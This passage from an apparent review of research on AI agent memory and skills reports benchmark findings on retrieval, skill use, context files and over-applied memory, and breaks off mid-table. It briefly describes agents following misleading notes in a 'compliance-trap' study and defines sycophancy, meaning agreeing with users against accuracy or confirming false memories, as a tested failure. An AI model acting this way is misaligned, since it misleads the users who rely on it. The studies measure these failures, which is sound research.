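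To find out why the system with Mem0 failed, Feng and colleagues reran 722 cases in which it had passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original conversation containing the preference. If the model then passed, they classified the case as a retrieval failure. If it still failed, they gave it the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy." They classified the case as a comprehension failure if the plain statement fixed it and as an application failure if it didn't.

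| How the user revealed the preference | Cases | Retrieval (%) | Comprehension (%) | Application (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7 | 34.8 | 16.5 |
| In passing | 168 | 11.3 | 69.6 | 19.0 |
| Through behavior | 281 | 24.9 | 60.9 | 14.2 |
| All | 722 | 30.7 | 53.0 | 16.2 |

The comprehension label is doubtful because Mem0 delivers extracted facts rather than whole conversations, and the system had already recalled each of these preferences in the Know test. The picnic request may not have retrieved the allergy, in which case the plain statement fixed a retrieval failure. The clearest evidence that the model ignored memory is the 117 cases (16.2%) in which it had the preference in plain words and still didn't apply it.

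### How much of the loss is retrieval

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, attribute most errors to retrieval. They asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about the long conversations in LoCoMo, using three storage methods and three search methods. They counted a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if the search had not supplied enough information, including when the store itself lacked the detail, and as a utilization failure if the search had returned at least one relevant memory. Answers that contradicted the retrieved text were a small separate group.

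Across the nine combinations, retrieval failures affected 11 to 46% of all questions, and utilization failures 4 to 8%. The best combination stored raw conversation and used a language model to rerank the search results. It answered 81.1% of questions correctly. Retrieval failures accounted for 11.4% of questions, utilization failures for 6.2% and contradictions for 1.2%. If every correct answer drew on a relevant memory, the model missed roughly 8% of its opportunities to use one.

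The researchers also compared each answer with the same model's answer without memory, and labeled memory "ignored" if the answer didn't change. This happened on 7 to 10% of questions with the reranked search but on 18 to 29% with keyword search, which returned fewer relevant memories. In many of these cases, ignoring memory was probably harmless or even correct.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that how a system retrieves memories matters much more than how it writes them. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across search methods. They report that the writing method changes accuracy by 3 to 8 points, but in their keyword-search results, accuracy ranged from 49.4% for extracted facts to 62.7% for summaries, a gap of 13.3 points.

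LoCoMo questions also make it clear which memories are relevant. To answer "When did Alice adopt her dog?", the model only has to repeat the date from a memory about the adoption. An agent planning a picnic has to notice for itself that a memory about an allergy matters. The low utilization losses on LoCoMo are therefore compatible with the much larger losses in Act tests and refund tasks.

### A chat companion with the whole history

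*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) found a much larger gap in real conversations. (The benchmark shares its name with Xu and colleagues' unrelated method for judging trajectories.) For four months, 40 people kept a diary with "Luke", a chat companion running on GPT-4.1-mini. From 1,872 sessions, the researchers selected 72 moments when a user referred back to something or asked whether Luke remembered it.

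At each of these moments, the model was tested on direct questions about the facts involved, 316 in all, and on its normal reply to the user. With the entire history in its context window, it answered 78.8% of the direct questions correctly, but its normal replies referred to only 7.9% of the facts.

In one session, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind, but didn't name any of the music. When asked directly about the music, it listed Bruno Mars and four Japanese artists.

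The 7.9% figure exaggerates the failure, because a good reply needn't mention every fact. Naming just one of the recommended artists would have shown that Luke remembered. A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, and 16 of 72 did (22.2%). Even that judgment is uncertain, because two people who rated a sample agreed only moderately (κ = 0.57).

In the 48 sessions with usable ratings, users were more satisfied when the reply showed memory, by 0.56 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.98). Accuracy on the direct questions had no such association with satisfaction. The sample is small, and because the comparison is observational, users may have preferred the replies that showed memory for other reasons.

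*Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), another conversational study, found more favorable results. It measured how often each kind of retrieved memory appeared in GPT-4o's responses. Memories that contained the answer appeared most often and irrelevant ones least often, and use of every kind fell slightly as the system retrieved more. GPT-4o could therefore distinguish useful memories from useless ones to some extent, but search had already narrowed the choice to a few memories, whereas Luke's model had months of conversation to draw on.

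### Why specific advice might have more effect

In one set of experiments, agents did just as well with symbols in place of their lessons, but agents in another set often followed a note that sent them to the wrong page. The difference may be that agents act more readily on text that names a specific action they can take now. An agent told to "click the orange Refund button" has almost nothing to work out, but "verify identity when results are ambiguous" requires it to decide when and how to act.

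Several results fit this hypothesis. The lesson that led to the wrong refund was condensed experience, but it named a condition the agent could check and a click to avoid. In the compliance-trap study, a wrong note did less harm when its button names and positions matched nothing on the page. Raw trajectories also contain exact actions, which may be one reason agents depend on them more than on lessons.

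However, specific facts don't seem to be enough. A refund amount is specific, yet agents often failed to use the latest one, usually when an older amount appeared beside it. Similarly, "This user has a pollen allergy" doesn't specify where to hold the picnic. If the hypothesis is right, whether agents use a memory depends on how directly its text specifies an action.

Other differences could also explain the contrast. A general lesson often repeats what the model would do anyway, so following it changes nothing visible, while the wrong notes always recommended something new. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared success rates, while the compliance-trap researchers checked individual actions. The compliance-trap researchers also wrote their notes for the exact task, whereas a memory system retrieves lessons that may not fit.

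None of these experiments varies specificity while holding everything else fixed. A suitable test would use four notes of similar length for each task: general and specific versions of both correct and wrong advice. Each note would recommend something the agent doesn't do unaided, and the researchers would record the agent's next actions as well as whether it succeeds. If specificity matters, the specific notes should change the agent's actions more often than the general ones. If only novelty matters, all four should change them about equally often.

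## Whether agents open skills, follow them and gain from them

A skill usually gives steps, commands and file formats, so it is some of the most specific text an agent's store can hold. But the agent has to open an installed skill before those steps enter the context window, and then it has to follow them. Even an agent that follows a skill may not benefit from it.

### What an agent sees before it opens a skill

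*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main coding agents load skills. When a session starts, the harness scans its skill folders and puts only each skill's name and short description in the context window. The model uses these to decide whether to open a skill's full instructions, and it reads any scripts or reference files when it needs them.

Showing the agent only a short description of each skill saves space. Li and colleagues found that the median instruction file has about 1,200 tokens, so loading 100 files of that length would take about 120,000 tokens. But the agent then has to decide whether to open a skill based on a sentence or two. Suppose the online shop has a skill called "release-prep", described as "Prepares a release of the shop's code". An agent asked to "ship the April changes" has to recognize that this means a release. If the skill also explains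 how to update the database safely but the description leaves that out, an agent with a database task has no reason to open it.

The harness also affects the choice, because it determines which folders to scan, how to present the descriptions and how many of them fit.

### Skills that stay closed

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a test on Next.js, the company's web framework. The tasks required Next.js 16 features missing from the model's training data, so the agent had good reason to consult the documentation. When the documentation came as a skill, the agent did not open it in 56% of cases.

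| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| The skill | 53% |
| The skill, with an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

With the explicit instruction, the agent opened the skill in over 95% of cases, but the wording affected the results. When told that it "must" invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one task, it wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to a configuration file. When told to explore the project before opening the skill, it made both changes.

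Vercel suggests that the index worked best because it left the agent no decision to make. This is only partly true, because the index listed file names and the agent still had to open the files. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation over knowledge from training. The last two rows of the table therefore differ in the wording of the instruction, the detail of the index, and whether the agent had to open a skill.

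The skill alone brought no gain, even though the agent opened it in 44% of cases. The agent may have opened it mainly on tasks it could already do, or the test may have been too small to show a modest gain. Vercel does not name the model or give the number of tests. Every pass rate in the article matches a whole number out of 19, so there may have been only 19 tests, with 10, 10, 15 and 19 passes. The difference between 10 and 19 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but this is one company's test on its own framework.

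Li and colleagues found that agents had less trouble opening skills. On their benchmark, the remaining failures often happened after the agent had already opened one of the task's skills. However, each task came with only the skills chosen for it, usually three or fewer, so an agent could open them all without wasting much effort.

### Choosing from a larger library

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tested what happens when the intended skill is mixed with others. For each task, they built a pool containing that skill and other real skills. They chose the other skills at random, for their similarity to the intended one, or for their dissimilarity to it. They ran three separate tests on the same pools. In the first, an embedding model ranked the skills. In the second, an agent picked the skills it would use, without doing the task. In the third, an agent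 did the task with the whole pool available, and the researchers recorded which skills it used.

When agents only had to pick a skill, they picked the right one much less often if the pool included similar-looking skills. During real tasks, precision fell from 29.6% with five skills in the pool to 3.3% with 100. Precision is usually defined as the share of the skills an agent used that were the intended one. Opening skills at random would give 20% and 1%, so the agents did better than chance with both pool sizes. Precision also falls when an agent opens extra skills, so it can be low even if the agent opened the right one.

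Despite this, task success stayed stable when the pool contained confusable skills. Jiang and colleagues conclude that using the intended skill is neither sufficient nor necessary for success, because related skills sometimes gave useful guidance too. The agents may also have been able to do many of these tasks without a skill.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, also reports that searching a skill library as one flat list can work less well as the library grows. It cites a benchmark on which agents used skills often but gained little from them.

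### Whether agents follow standing instructions

Context files make it simpler to test whether agents follow instructions, because the harness loads the files and the agent doesn't have to open them. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents coding tasks with and without context files. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

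The evaluation used two sets of Python tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from well-known repositories that had no context files, so each agent wrote one for the repository beforehand. The second, a new benchmark, has 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had already written context files. The table shows averages over the four agents. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the files had no effect.

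| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in success (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | The agent | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| New benchmark | The agent | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| New benchmark | Developers | +2.4 | 0.21 | at most +19% |

Neither kind of file changed success significantly, although the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own (p = 0.038).

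The context files changed what the agents did, so the lack of a gain wasn't because agents ignored them. With a context file, agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used repository-specific tools more. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Some of that gap comes from differences between repositories, since a context file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. But agents also used uv more with the context file than without it on the same tasks.

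This extra work accounts for much of the added cost. The context files also made GPT-5.2 produce 14 to 22% more reasoning tokens, and GPT-5.1 mini 2 to 10% more.

Descriptions of a repository's layout were less useful than instructions. Most of the context files contained an overview, but the overviews didn't meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took to reach a file it needed to change. GPT-5.1 mini took longer. It ran several commands to find the context file and sometimes read it more than once, even though the text was already in its context window.

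Following context files may not have led to success partly because Gloaguen and colleagues counted a task as solved if its tests passed. A rule about which package manager to use or how to name functions may matter a great deal to the developers without affecting any test. For the new benchmark, a language model had also rewritten every task description in detailed, precise terms, which may have supplied some of the information a context file would otherwise add.

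### Always in context or read on demand

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared two ways of giving agents guidance about a repository. In the always-on condition, the agent's prompt included the full AGENTS.md. In the selective condition, the agent got a hint that it could consult a folder of topic files, and it chose whether to read them. The tasks came from merged changes to three Python repositories, and each agent attempted each task three times per condition.

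| Delivery | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | Codex, GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Always on | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Selective | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. In Khatri's simulation, a study with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The comparison also mixes delivery with length, because in two of the three repositories the topic files contained roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md.

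The clearest change in behavior came from a warning in the AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler, that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without any guidance, 2.44 times with the file always in context, and 1.67 times with selective delivery. Its attempts took about 24% less time in both conditions with guidance. The result covers only five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the main analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it shows how a file can save time without raising the success rate.

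Khatri also examined failures that came close to passing and found that the agents mostly lacked engineering skill rather than facts about the repository. One task required refreshing a login token in advance, but the agent only retried after a request had failed. Adding the real AGENTS.md never turned any of these failures into a pass.

Vercel's large gain from an index in AGENTS.md may be due to its tasks, which depended on new features that the model could not have learned in training but that the documentation described. A context file can supply a missing fact much more easily than it can improve an agent's judgment about design.

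Khatri proposes another explanation for the conflicting results. The two agents often differed in which tasks were borderline, meaning that the agent sometimes passed them and sometimes failed. A context file can make much difference only on borderline tasks, so studies of different agents could disagree even on similar tasks. This is plausible, but Khatri describes the work of Gloaguen and colleagues as a study of Claude-family agents. That study also tested Codex and Qwen Code, and it found no significant gain overall.

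### Gains from hand-picked skills

Skills have done better than context files in tests where someone chose the skills for the task. The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science, and each task comes with skills that experts selected. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task, with and without the skills. Average success rose 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

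The table shows some of the combinations. OpenHands is an open-source harness, and Gemini CLI is Google's.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
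| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The harness clearly affects how much an agent gains from skills. Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in both harnesses without skills, but skills raised its score by 7 points more in Claude Code than in the other harness.

An agent that already solves many tasks has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report a normalized gain:

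$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skills}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}$$

The skills turned about 33% of previously failed attempts into successes for GPT-5.5 in OpenHands (15.8/48.5), and about 5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest agent, which gained least even on this measure. In *REM* and *VibeMemBench*, by contrast, memory tended to help the agents that did worse without it. A weak agent may be unable to carry out a long expert procedure even when it has the instructions.

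The largest gains came on tasks that required knowledge the agents lacked. In one, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs succeeded. The skill included the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and instructions for fitting it, and the success rate rose to 68.5%. Gains averaged 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where the models already have more of the required knowledge.

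Fewer and shorter skills seemed to help more. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, compared with 10.1 for those with four or more. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points. But these groups contain different tasks, and tasks that need long instructions may be harder to teach. Li and colleagues also report using a sliding context window of 8,000 tokens, so a long skill could push out earlier parts of the run.

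The benchmark had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so it cannot measure how much of the gain came from the skills' content. However, extra text alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.9% to 68.5%.

### When skills lower success

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse on average with skills than without them. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four fewer successes. Drops this small may be due to chance on some of the 13 tasks.

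The recorded runs still show how skills can do harm. In one task, the agent had to schedule exams and could use any method, but the skills favored integer programming, an exact and computationally heavy approach. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of the same tasks, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved this task in all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. One of the successful runs used a simpler local search. GPT-5.5 solved the task every time with the same skills. In one run, its exact solver was also cut off, but it switched to a simpler method and finished.

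Results from software projects are less favorable. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han and colleagues, 2026) tested skills in real software repositories. Cheng and colleagues summarize the results as limited gains, with some regressions where a skill conflicted with the project's context. In the shop, this could happen if a release skill's steps were correct in general but assumed a newer version of the framework than the shop uses.

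### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before attempting each task in a fresh session. Success fell below the level without skills by 8.1 points for Claude Code, 11.3 for Codex and 11.5 for Gemini CLI. In 10 of 12 runs that the researchers inspected, the agent showed no sign of having read the skill. Where it did, errors in the skill could be costly. One skill insisted that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimeters, and the agent converted them without checking and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept that reading too.)

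Jiang and colleagues got much better results by having a model write skills from completed runs. The results depended on whether those runs had succeeded. They used GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Benchmark | No skill | Skill from five successful runs | Skill from five failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
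| Codex | SkillsBench | 50.8 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| Codex | Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9 | 74.6 | 43.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemini CLI | SkillsBench | 47.6 | 74.3 | 41.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

Skills from successful runs helped in all six cases, and skills from failed runs did harm in all six. Li and colleagues' results probably differ because their agents had to write skills without solving the task, so those skills weren't based on successful runs. The gains may also be inflated, because the skills seem to have been tested on the same tasks that supplied the runs, in which case a skill could contain part of the solution.

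On average, these skills also beat cleaned-up records of the same runs by 6.06 points. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that raw trajectories usually beat lessons. The skills and records were also delivered differently, since the agent could open the skill files when needed but was given the records directly.

Jiang and colleagues then labeled a sample of trajectories by how the skill had affected the run. In 65.7% of the skill cases, the skill mainly kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, and in 4.5% it supplied a missing fact. The flood task suggests that skills written by experts supply missing knowledge more often, since a skill distilled from a model's own runs can contain little that the model could not already find out.

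### The same skills in different agents

Cheng and colleagues ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three harnesses, including OpenClaw (a general-purpose agent) and OpenCode (a coding agent). Unlike Li and colleagues, they explicitly told the agents to consult and use the skills. The table gives success rates without and with skills, and the gain in points.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
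|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42% → 54% (+11.9) | 34% → 44% (+10.3) | 2% → 7% (+4.6) |
| OpenClaw | 31% → 48% (+17.2) | 36% → 50% (+14.6) | 3% → 17% (+13.8) |
| OpenCode | 24% → 44% (+19.5) | 36% → 48% (+11.9) | 13% → 25% (+11.1) |

All nine combinations improved, which supports the main result of SkillsBench. The size of the gain was less consistent. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 19.7 points in one study and 11.9 in the other, even though the agent in the second was told to use the skills. Different settings, software versions or chance could explain the gap.

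Cheng and colleagues also report that on 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%), the same skills raised success in some combinations and lowered it in others. The exam-scheduling task shows that the effect can be real, but the count probably overstates how common it is, because each combination had only three runs per condition. If an agent solves a task half the time with or without skills, two sets of three runs will differ in their number of successes 69% of the time. Over nine combinations, chance alone would often produce both a gain and a loss.

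### Why an installed library delivers less

The gains above come from tests in which a person had already found the right skill. Dong and colleagues describe such results as an upper bound on what skills contribute in practice. An agent with an installed library has to notice that a skill applies, choose it over similar ones and follow it. Using the wrong skill may be worse than using none. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks without skills, 56% with hand-picked ones and 46% with a library to search. It then gains only 6 percentage points from the library, compared with 16 from the hand-picked skills.

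Skill quality adds to the gap, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by their own 12-point quality score. The skills in the benchmark average 10.1, compared with 6.2 for community skills in general. Li and colleagues also rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This makes the benchmark better at comparing agents, but the 16.6-point gain is therefore not an estimate of the benefit on a typical task.

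Cheng and colleagues measured part of this gap by replacing the benchmark's skills with ones from public marketplaces. They searched 37,596 published skills for replacements and tested them on the 23 tasks that come with a single skill. For each task, they used text search and embeddings to select 50 candidates, which Claude Opus 4.6 ranked by relevance after reading their full instructions. The table shows how many of 69 runs succeeded, calculated from the reported percentages.

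| Agent | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Top-ranked marketplace skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 25 | 34 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 20 | 31 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 12 | 13 | 10 |

With the marketplace skills, GPT-5.5 kept about half of the gain and DeepSeek kept about three quarters, while Qwen did slightly worse than with no skill. These proportions are rough because the counts are small.

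The skill ranked most relevant to a task was not always the most useful. In a task about cleaning laboratory data, the top-ranked skill could convert medical units only if the agent already knew which units the data used, and working that out was part of the task. The second-ranked skill covered more of the required steps, including removing incomplete records and checking values against clinical ranges. When Cheng and colleagues reranked the top five candidates by how many of a task's required operations they supported, each agent succeeded in three or four more runs with the new first choices.

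Even this test is easier than ordinary use in some respects. A strong model had read every candidate in full, and the agent received one skill with an instruction to use it. In an ordinary session, the agent would see a list of descriptions and no instruction. The test is harder in another respect, because the researchers excluded copies of the benchmark's own skills from the marketplace candidates, which a real search might sometimes find.

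SkillBuffBench is designed to measure the whole gap directly. It compares no skill, a hand-picked skill and an installed library on the same tasks, using 11 models in each of four harnesses. It also runs each comparison with memory on and off, because an agent that remembers an earlier success may not need the skill. Dong and colleagues have published the design but no results yet. The 3,168 planned runs cover only four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology, so the first results will show little about how much the gap varies from task to task.

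## When memory is applied where it does not belong

An agent can also do harm by giving a true memory too much weight. Suppose an assistant has correctly stored that a user has a nut allergy, and she asks for a macaron recipe for her sister. If the assistant silently replaces the almond flour, the sister gets a different recipe because of a fact about someone else. This is over-applying, which means letting an item influence an action or answer more than the task warrants. Search does little to prevent this, because the allergy and the recipe are both about food.

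### A standard of proper use

To call an influence excessive, researchers need a standard for how much would have been right. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCALIB*, set one for each separate statement in memory, with three levels:

- *Ignore*: the statement leaves no specific trace in the answer.
- *Bound*: it adds or adjusts supporting detail, without deciding the main conclusion.
- *Control*: it determines or constrains a main conclusion or recommendation.

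*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar scale for user preferences (ignore, support, dominate).

The nut allergy can belong at any of the three levels, depending on the request. If the sister will bake and eat the macarons herself, the assistant should ignore the allergy. If the user will eat them too, the allergy should control the choice of flour. If it's unclear who will eat them, the assistant should give bounded support: the usual recipe, plus a line about replacing the almond flour in case the user plans to have some.

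### Scoring too much and too little

Cao and colleagues' benchmark, MemCalib, has 15,000 examples from health, general assistance and coding, including 1,500 for testing. Each example gives a model a request and several paragraphs of memory. A language model built the examples by taking questions from public datasets, moving some of their details into memory, and adding irrelevant facts. The model under test writes a single answer, even for coding questions, so the benchmark measures over-applying memory in text rather than in actions.

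In one example, a user asks which medical evaluations doctors recommend for a couple who have not conceived. The answer should depend mainly on the memory that the couple has been trying for three years, and to a limited extent on the user's age, 21. The model should ignore memories about the user's thesis on the sociology of access to infertility treatment and about a tray for displaying coins.

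A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judges how much influence each statement actually had. With ignore, bound and control as 0, 1 and 2, let ℓᵢ be the ideal level of statement i and aᵢ its actual level. Over-use O and under-use U for one answer are

$$O=\sum_i \max(a_i-\ell_i,\,0), \qquad U=\sum_i \max(\ell_i-a_i,\,0)$$

and the calibration score is

$$\text{score}=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{O+U}$$

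Suppose the answer to the couple is mostly about unequal access to treatment. The thesis should have had no effect on the answer but determined most of its content, which adds 2 to over-use. Suppose the answer also mentions the three years only in passing and doesn't base its recommendation on them. That statement is then used at level 1 instead of 2, which adds 1 to under-use. If everything else is right, the score is (1/2)³ = 0.125. The benchmark also reports a severity for each error, 1 − (1/2)ᴼ and 1 − (1/2)ᵁ, here 0.75 and 0.5. Because the score depends only on the totals, two passing mentions of irrelevant facts lower it as much as one irrelevant fact that determines most of the answer.

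An answer is exact if both totals are zero. The table gives averages over three runs, with all figures multiplied by 100.

| Model | Score | Exact | Over-use severity | Under-use severity | Answers with some over-use | Answers with some under-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3 | 28.4 | 38.5 | 22.9 | 53.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.4 | 19.1 | 48.9 | 24.8 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
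| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.5 | 20.0 | 53.8 | 19.9 | 68.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.0 | 18.0 | 51.7 | 24.7 | 68.3 | 37.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4 | 18.2 | 52.1 | 23.4 | 67.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34.2 | 17.8 | 50.1 | 27.5 | 66.1 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.7 | 17.0 | 55.6 | 20.9 | 73.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 15.3 | 37.2 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.5 | 12.2 | 64.8 | 19.9 | 80.2 | 31.1 |

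Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave every statement the right influence in 28.4% of its answers. About 18% of its answers contained both kinds of error. All the models ran without extended reasoning, which might have improved their results.

Cao and colleagues conclude that most models lean towards over-use. That is true per answer, but largely because an average example contains about 13 statements to ignore and only 2.4 that should have any influence, which gives a model many more chances to over-use than to under-use. If errors were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's figures would imply that it over-used about 5% of the statements it could over-use and under-used about 17% of those it could under-use.

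The exact scores also depend on many small judgments. On 150 randomly chosen statements, a human annotator agreed with the judge 96.7% of the time. But an average answer involves nearly 16 such judgments, so at that rate there would be about one disagreement for every two answers. Most disagreements were between bound and control. On a second sample, chosen to include rarer combinations of levels, agreement was 74.0%.

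### Why correcting one error can worsen the other

Cao and colleagues also trained three models to use memory better. They first trained each one on good answers, then tried several reinforcement learning methods. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same request (eight in this study). Training then makes every token more likely in answers that score above the group's average, and less likely in answers that score below it.

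An answer to the couple might use the three years properly but also bring in the thesis, which is irrelevant. GRPO gives the whole answer one grade, so a poor grade discourages the good sentence along with the bad one. A model trained this way may learn to rely on memory either more or less heavily overall, without learning which statements matter.

The reward formula probably explains which way GRPO pushed these models. It divides each reward or penalty by the number of statements with the same ideal level. When 13 statements should be ignored and one should control the output, letting an irrelevant statement control it lowers the total reward by 3/13, or 0.23, while ignoring the controlling statement lowers it by 3. The model therefore gains much more from fixing under-use than from fixing over-use.

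The table shows the percentage of answers with some over-use of memory, then the percentage with some under-use. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that compares answers on each kind of error separately, then combines the results into one grade.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 32.8 / 50.2 | 23.1 / 35.1 | 24.1 / 26.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 / 19.4 | 28.1 / 10.1 | 26.8 / 10.1 |
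| GDPO | 24.8 / 24.0 | 27.3 / 12.5 | 25.0 / 10.9 |
| MemCalib-RL | 23.5 / 12.3 | 15.3 / 22.6 | 20.4 / 12.4 |

GRPO increased over-use in all three models while greatly reducing under-use. The researchers call this a "calibration seesaw", although the two changed by very different amounts.

Their own method, MemCalib-RL, tries to reward or penalize the particular words that a memory affected. It first sorts the statements into nine groups by ideal and actual level, such as "should be ignored but controlled the answer", and compares each group's reward across the eight answers. It then removes one group's statements from memory, keeps the answer fixed, and recalculates the probability of each token:

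$$d_t=\log p(y_t \mid \text{all memory})-\log p(y_t \mid \text{memory without the group})$$

Here y_t is token t of the answer, and both probabilities also depend on the request and the earlier tokens. If a word about unequal access has a probability of 0.30 with the thesis in memory and 0.10 without it, d is log 3, or about 1.10. The penalty for over-use falls mostly on that word because the thesis made it more likely.

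Under-use is harder to locate because something is missing from the answer. MemCalib-RL identifies tokens with a negative d, which the model wrote even though the neglected memory made them less likely. An example might be advice to keep trying for a few more months, when the couple has already tried for three years. Tokens with a positive d may reflect some of the memory's proper influence, so penalizing them could make under-use worse.

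The method then spreads the penalty unevenly across the answer's tokens while keeping the average the same. Suppose an answer has four tokens with a penalty of −1 each, and two of them share the blame equally. With the setting the researchers used, those two receive −1.75 each and the other two receive −0.25 each.

MemCalib-RL reduced both kinds of error in all three models compared with the first round of training. It did not beat GRPO on under-use in Ministral or Qwen3.5, but it had the highest share of exact answers in every model. For Qwen3-8B, that share was 67.9%, compared with 57.9% for GDPO. The model gave the right influence to 94.5% of the statements that should control the answer, up from 74.2%, and correctly ignored 97.7% of irrelevant statements, up from 96.7%, so the gain did not come from ignoring more memory.

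The same judge supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so the model may have learned to match some of that judge's grading tendencies, but MemCalib-RL still ranked first under a different judge. On 150 requests from the benchmark in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, without further training, MemCalib-RL raised the share of preferences that Qwen3-8B used correctly from 62.0% to 78.1%. But the share it wrongly left unused also rose, from 3.5% to 8.8%, so outside its own benchmark the training did make the model somewhat more likely to ignore preferences.

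### Personal details that don't belong in the answer

In conversation, over-applying memory often means bringing up the user's life for no good reason. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalization and tests for three types of it with 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users.

*Irrelevance* means adding personal details that the question doesn't call for. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, as when a cooking enthusiast asks about internet protocols. Others are written to prompt the agent to use a personal detail that doesn't apply. For example, when a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover, the agent may answer as if the player were injured.

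*Repetition* means falling back on the same memories for different questions. The benchmark turns N answers to related questions into embeddings and calculates

$$S=1-\bar{s}$$

where s̄ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, S is 0.4.

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. In one example, an engineer at an electric-car company asks a question that assumes electric cars never cause emissions. In others, the user invites the agent to support an extreme value judgment or to "remember" something the user never said.

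The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, where higher is better. The overall score weights the three types equally. RAG here means plain search over past conversations, and the other three are memory systems.

| Memory | Unrelated questions | Bait | Repetition | False facts | Values | False memories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
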